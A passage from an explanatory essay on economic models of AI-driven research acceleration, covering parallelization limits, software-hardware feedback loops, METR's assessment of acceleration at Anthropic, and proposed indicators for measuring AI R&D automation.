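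Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that the equations are implausible for very large amounts of labour. He gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Better tools, such as an accurate simulation of the production line, would let more engineers work at once, but someone has to develop those tools first.

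Trammell therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology, which includes everything that helps researchers divide up their work and combine the results. In his model the useful amount of research is the smaller of two quantities:

useful research = min(research inputs available, research inputs that can usefully work at once)

He identifies two causes of the limit in AI research. Some steps in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips let a company run more experiments at once but don't make any single experiment finish sooner. Researchers also have to avoid duplicating plans, learn from each other's results and combine their work, which gets harder as their number grows.

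Unlike a shortage of compute, this limit would remain even if chips were plentiful. Trying every possibility at once is infeasible. A model with ten trillion one-bit parameters has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, and storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

Progress after full automation depends on how fast parallelization technology improves. If it keeps up with the growth in research inputs, the usual result holds. If it improves more slowly than research inputs grow but faster than the technological frontier, progress still explodes, but later. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

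In the simulation's equations, if the amount of labour that can usefully work at once doubles q times for every doubling of software, the effective r is r × q, and progress accelerates if that is above 1. This means q has to be above 0.83 at the median r of 1.2, or above 0.28 at an r of 3.6. If the amount of labour that can usefully work at once stays where it was when ASARA arrived, the median run makes 1.4 years of progress in twelve months, the same as when better AI researchers never start work.

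These values of q illustrate how the argument changes Forethought's forecast, but nobody has measured q. Trammell says the question "has barely been studied". He thinks past research rarely ran into this limit, because the number of researchers grew slowly enough for tools and organisation to keep up. If he is right, historical data would contain little information about the limit. In his model, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion with fixed inputs, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one.

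He also gives reasons why the limit might be high. AI researchers can start with identical knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training, so the number that can usefully work together may rise sharply when they replace people. Half of ASARA's advantage, on a logarithmic scale, comes from thinking faster, which does not require more researchers to work in parallel but would not shorten the experiments.

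The limit also matters less if each AI researcher gets better at the job. The *AI Futures Model*, which replaced the models behind *AI 2027*, represents this as better research taste. Trammell accepts that AI could improve in this way much faster than people can. Forethought's models convert smarter AI into extra copies. If a gain in intelligence counts as a million more researchers, a limit on headcount seems to apply to it, even though one much better researcher needs no coordination. Davidson has said that greater intelligence would probably drive most of the progress, so applying Trammell's limit to all of the simulated labour would be too pessimistic.

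Copies of one AI tend to think alike. Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics might have developed more slowly with a hundred copies of Einstein than with one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers will eventually make AI teams more diverse than human teams, but says today's AI teams are much less diverse.

To measure the limit, he proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model called NanoGPT more efficiently. Researchers would record how much progress each group makes in a fixed period and the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. They could then test whether better coordination tools increase that size. It would be hard to separate the effects of crowding from those of ideas running out. The experiment could provide a measurement to replace Forethought's guess for λ and test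 whether λ stays constant.

### Software and hardware together

Forethought held the supply of chips fixed to isolate the software loop. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues drop that restriction in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). They model a network of sectors in which research and automation in one sector make research in the others more productive. They also include an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research.

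Growth accelerates in their model if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. A simplified version with only two technologies shows why several weak loops can do what none of them could do alone. Suppose AI labour is proportional to software times hardware, and AI does all the research on both. If labour doubles, software can double r₁ times and hardware r₂ times before their growth rates fall back to where they were. Together these improvements double labour r₁ + r₂ times. Progress therefore accelerates if:

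r₁ + r₂ > 1

With r₁ at 0.8 and r₂ at 0.3, software progress would fade if chips stayed the same, but progress would accelerate if software and hardware improved together. If AI did only 5% of hardware research, hardware's contribution would shrink to roughly 0.05 × r₂, and r₂ would have to exceed 4 to make up for the same shortfall in software.

Davidson and colleagues' own simulation, which they describe as simple, is calibrated to recent trends in AI. It assumes full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Six years is the time until the equations break down, not the time to reach a stated amount of progress, so it can't be converted directly into Forethought's years of progress. The result does suggest that modest automation outside software could keep an explosion going after the period Forethought simulated.

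This matters most to Forethought's forecast in the runs where r starts slightly below 1. About a tenth of its draws lie between 0.8 and 1. The software loop fades in those runs, but better chips might revive it. Chips take so long to make that they would probably arrive too late to change the forecast for a single year by much. The simulation is more likely to underestimate the total size of an explosion over five or ten years than its speed in the first year.

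The six-year result also depends on automating 5% of everything outside software. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, an early version of the work (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, April 2025), opens with the claim that automating AI research would be enough, since AI engineers could solve the remaining problems themselves. The simulation does not test that claim, because it does not automate AI research alone.

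Davidson and colleagues also consider tasks that AI cannot yet do. If research needs all of its tasks, the ones left to people could slow the whole process. They find that these bottlenecks do not change the result as long as automation advances fast enough. Forethought's simulation avoids the problem by starting from full automation. Chan and colleagues point out that there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow progress.

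Davidson and Houlden wrote this paper with the economists Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek, and Korinek also co-wrote the 17-month projection. The paper extends Forethought's approach to more sectors and is not an independent test of it.

### Where the models agree and differ

In all of these models, progress depends on how fast the research workforce grows relative to how quickly ideas get harder to find. Davidson and Houlden, Chan and colleagues, and Trammell agree that, with fixed hardware, progress cannot keep accelerating if r is below 1. None of them expects software to become infinitely good. Their equations reach infinity after 11 months, 19 months or six years, which only shows that each model must have stopped being accurate by then.

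Each disagreement comes from a different assumption:

| Disagreement | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|
| Whether a tenfold software pace takes about 3 months or 17 | Whether full automation brings an immediate jump |
| How quickly progress accelerates at a given r | How much a doubling of research labour helps |
| Whether r above 1 is enough for an explosion | Whether an unlimited number of researchers can usefully work at once |
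| Whether acceleration ends before returns fall | Whether rounds of research have a minimum length |
| Whether an explosion can continue if r is below 1 for software | Whether hardware and the economy also improve |

Ord's and Trammell's objections both imply less acceleration after ASARA arrives but leave much of the initial jump intact. They therefore count most against Forethought's four-month forecasts, which depend heavily on that acceleration. The forecast of three years of progress in one year is more robust, although the median run would only just reach it if rounds took three months.

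## Measurements inside AI companies

Forethought's simulation starts when AI has taken over all AI research, and no company has reached that point. Data from companies that have automated part of their research therefore can't confirm or refute the 57% forecast. The data can help researchers judge whether AI's contribution is growing about as fast as the gradual-boost variant assumes, and how many easy improvements will be gone by the time ASARA arrives.

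### How much of the research AI does

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code that the company approved in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025, according to company figures cited by Chan and colleagues. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the change behind this increase, from staff copying short snippets out of a chatbot to coding agents that could write and edit whole files. But writing code is only part of research, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint inside the company.

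A broader figure is the share of research and development work that Claude "leads", meaning it completes the work with only high-level human supervision. This rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, so the figure depends on how well Claude judges its own role. If AI did 26% of the work in no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with the rest, or smaller, if Claude mainly leads the quick tasks.

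In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks OpenAI's agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. ASARA would, by definition, work without human intervention.

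Other evidence concerns judgement, which may be harder to automate than coding. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that models released in 2025 made the better decision half the time, and that Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. But Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

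### How much faster progress has become

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for progress that AI has "dramatically accelerated". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets this threshold if progress is, or is expected to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. As of September 2026, Anthropic had found no sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI.

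Newer estimates are higher. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. For the assessment, a small team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data, including test scores of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

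| Estimate | Pace relative to before |
|---|---|
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 |
| METR, using Anthropic's own index of test scores | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) |
| METR, overall judgement | About 2 (1.3–3) |
| METR, other ways of analysing the tests | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR, with other companies' models included | 1.4 |

The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 comes from adding models that Anthropic had not yet released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The last two rows, from Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), show how much the result depends on the choice of tests and models. METR also warns that progress may have been unusually slow in its comparison years, and that an index of easily checked tasks may exaggerate the real improvement.

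METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Suppose the overall pace of progress doubled, AI caused 80% of the increase, and compute still contributes as much as it did before, which was half of the earlier pace. Then AI has made software progress about 2.6 times as fast. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times for the overall pace corresponds to roughly 1.5 to 4.2 times for software.

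This growth broadly matches the gradual-boost variant. If AI's boost grows exponentially from the variant's initial 10% to a final eightfold speed-up, software progress reaches 2.6 times its old pace after a little over two years. Cunningham and colleagues report that estimates of AI's benefit to engineers were not conclusively above zero in February 2025, twenty months before METR's estimate. The real boost may therefore have grown slightly faster than the simulated one, but METR's range is consistent with any point from nine months to more than three years into the simulated rise.

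The estimate also makes the lowest values in Davidson and Houlden's range for the initial speed-up look doubtful. About a tenth of the range is below 2.6, but if partial automation already makes software progress 2.6 times as fast, full automation should speed it up more, unless the easy improvements run out first. However, Davidson and Houlden hold compute fixed, whereas Anthropic's acceleration happened while AI companies were adding chips for experiments and for running AI.

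Faster progress before ASARA could also weaken the explosion that follows. Davidson and Houlden lowered r from 1.7 to 1.2 because they expected software to improve by three orders of magnitude by 2030. If software kept improving 2.6 times as fast from late 2025 onwards, it would gain more than six orders of magnitude by 2030, and their rule would put r at about 0.6. More probably, ASARA would arrive earlier. Fewer new chips would have been added by that point, so software would have to provide more of the improvement needed to reach ASARA. Even with an early arrival, r could therefore be lower than 1.2, but METR's estimate can't show by how much.

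Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report with the company's own analysis.

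### Whether the acceleration could sustain itself

A doubling of the pace doesn't show that an explosion has begun, because the speed-up might not last. Cunningham and colleagues work out when AI would be enough to keep progress accelerating without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it could begin before full automation. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

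return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of software on AI capability > 1

The return to research resembles Forethought's r, except that research effort includes both labour and the compute used to run experiments and AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year, which gives a return of 1.

They measure the effect of software on capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' scores on many tests. Each tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points to the index, or about 4.5 points per doubling, and they assume software gains have the same effect.

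They have almost no data on how much a more capable AI adds to research effort, so they calculate how large this effect would have to be. With a return of 1, software that has become twice as good needs twice the research effort to keep improving at the same rate. The 4.5 points gained from making software twice as good must therefore double research effort, so each point must raise it by roughly 15%.

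To compare this with experience, Cunningham and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model available when Anthropic launched its coding agent in February 2025. In a survey for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but appears to be strengthening.

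The comparison could easily be wrong in either direction. They consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate, and it applies to people's work, which is only one input to research. If labour has a weight of one third, roughly the share of model development costs that went to salaries in an estimate they cite, a fourfold gain in labour adds about 3% to research effort per point, about a fifth of what the condition requires.

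But an average over 16 points would hide any recent strengthening. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last nine points, the gain would be 15% per point. The return to research is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list an estimate by Anson Ho that efficiency grows tenfold a year when all parts of AI development are included. This would raise the return to about 2 and lower the requirement to about 7%, which their figure of 9% already exceeds. Faster growth in research effort would raise the requirement again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months.

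In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calibration is useful for organising measurements, but it cannot show which side of the threshold companies are on.

Crossing the threshold might also produce only a short burst of faster progress. If AI is good at optimising some parts of the software and not others, the parts it can't improve will eventually hold back the rest. Some parts also have little room to improve. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can become at most twice as fast. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares a research agent to a robot that helps people pick apples, to represent the common observation that agents have so far found only the easiest improvements. If that is right, much of today's acceleration uses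 up improvements that would otherwise have been left for ASARA.

The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he estimated that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In Cunningham and colleagues' terms, a loop that weak would mean the same 16 points had made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. That range is consistent with their calculation if labour has a weight of one third, so he and they disagree partly about how much a more productive engineer contributes to research as a whole.

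Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises Naam's reasons. In OpenAI's data, AI automates only short pieces of research. Each gain in capability should speed up research by less than the last, and further progress will take exponentially more compute and money. Naam also saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating.

METR's assessment has weakened the last of these reasons. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that public models alone could suggest steady progress with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview. The scores of unreleased models, which Naam could not have used, make that reading much harder to defend for Anthropic. It remains possible for the industry as a whole, since METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

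The limits of today's agents show that full automation is some way off, but they provide little evidence about what would happen afterwards. Diminishing returns are a stronger objection, although r already accounts for them.

Anthropic, however, wrote in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, believe that productivity gains have not reached the level needed for an explosion but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

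METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, compute or data would prevent further acceleration over the next twelve months. But it has little confidence in this conclusion, which changed several times during its work. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Several forecasters shortened their timelines after METR published its findings. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz thinks some of them overreacted, and questions whether anyone should be so sensitive to the exact points on one graph.

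### Measurements that would test the model

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 indicators that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. Four of them concern only whether people can still oversee the research. Several of the others would help to test Forethought's inputs:

| Input to the simulation | Proposed indicator | Main difficulty |
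|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams on research tasks | Test tasks are tidier than real research |
| Returns to research (r) | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed test score, with researcher headcount | AI now supplies part of the labour |
| Substitution between labour and compute | How companies divide compute among activities, and compute's share of research spending | Compute's share was already rising before AI did much research |
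| Parallel-labour exponent (p) | None | |
| Distance to effective limits | None | |

Chan, Padarath and colleagues also propose staff surveys, which are easy to run but hard to interpret. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, while METR put the company's overall pace at about twice its earlier level. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

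Software that records how researchers spend their time would be more reliable, though it raises privacy problems. Companies could also keep lists of what AI may do without human approval. Both would help show how close a company is to the simulation's starting point.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheap survey that could help estimate p, which has not been measured. Managers would estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If Forethought's median values are right, they should expect 23% more progress with twice the researchers and 52% more with twice of both. Their answers would still be guesses, but a doubling is much closer to their experience than a 900-fold increase in labour.

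Companies may be least willing to publish the most useful figures. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that companies report some of them confidentially to governments, which could then publish totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect individual companies, but anyone estimating r or the elasticity of substitution would need each company's separate figures to match its progress to its own staff and compute.
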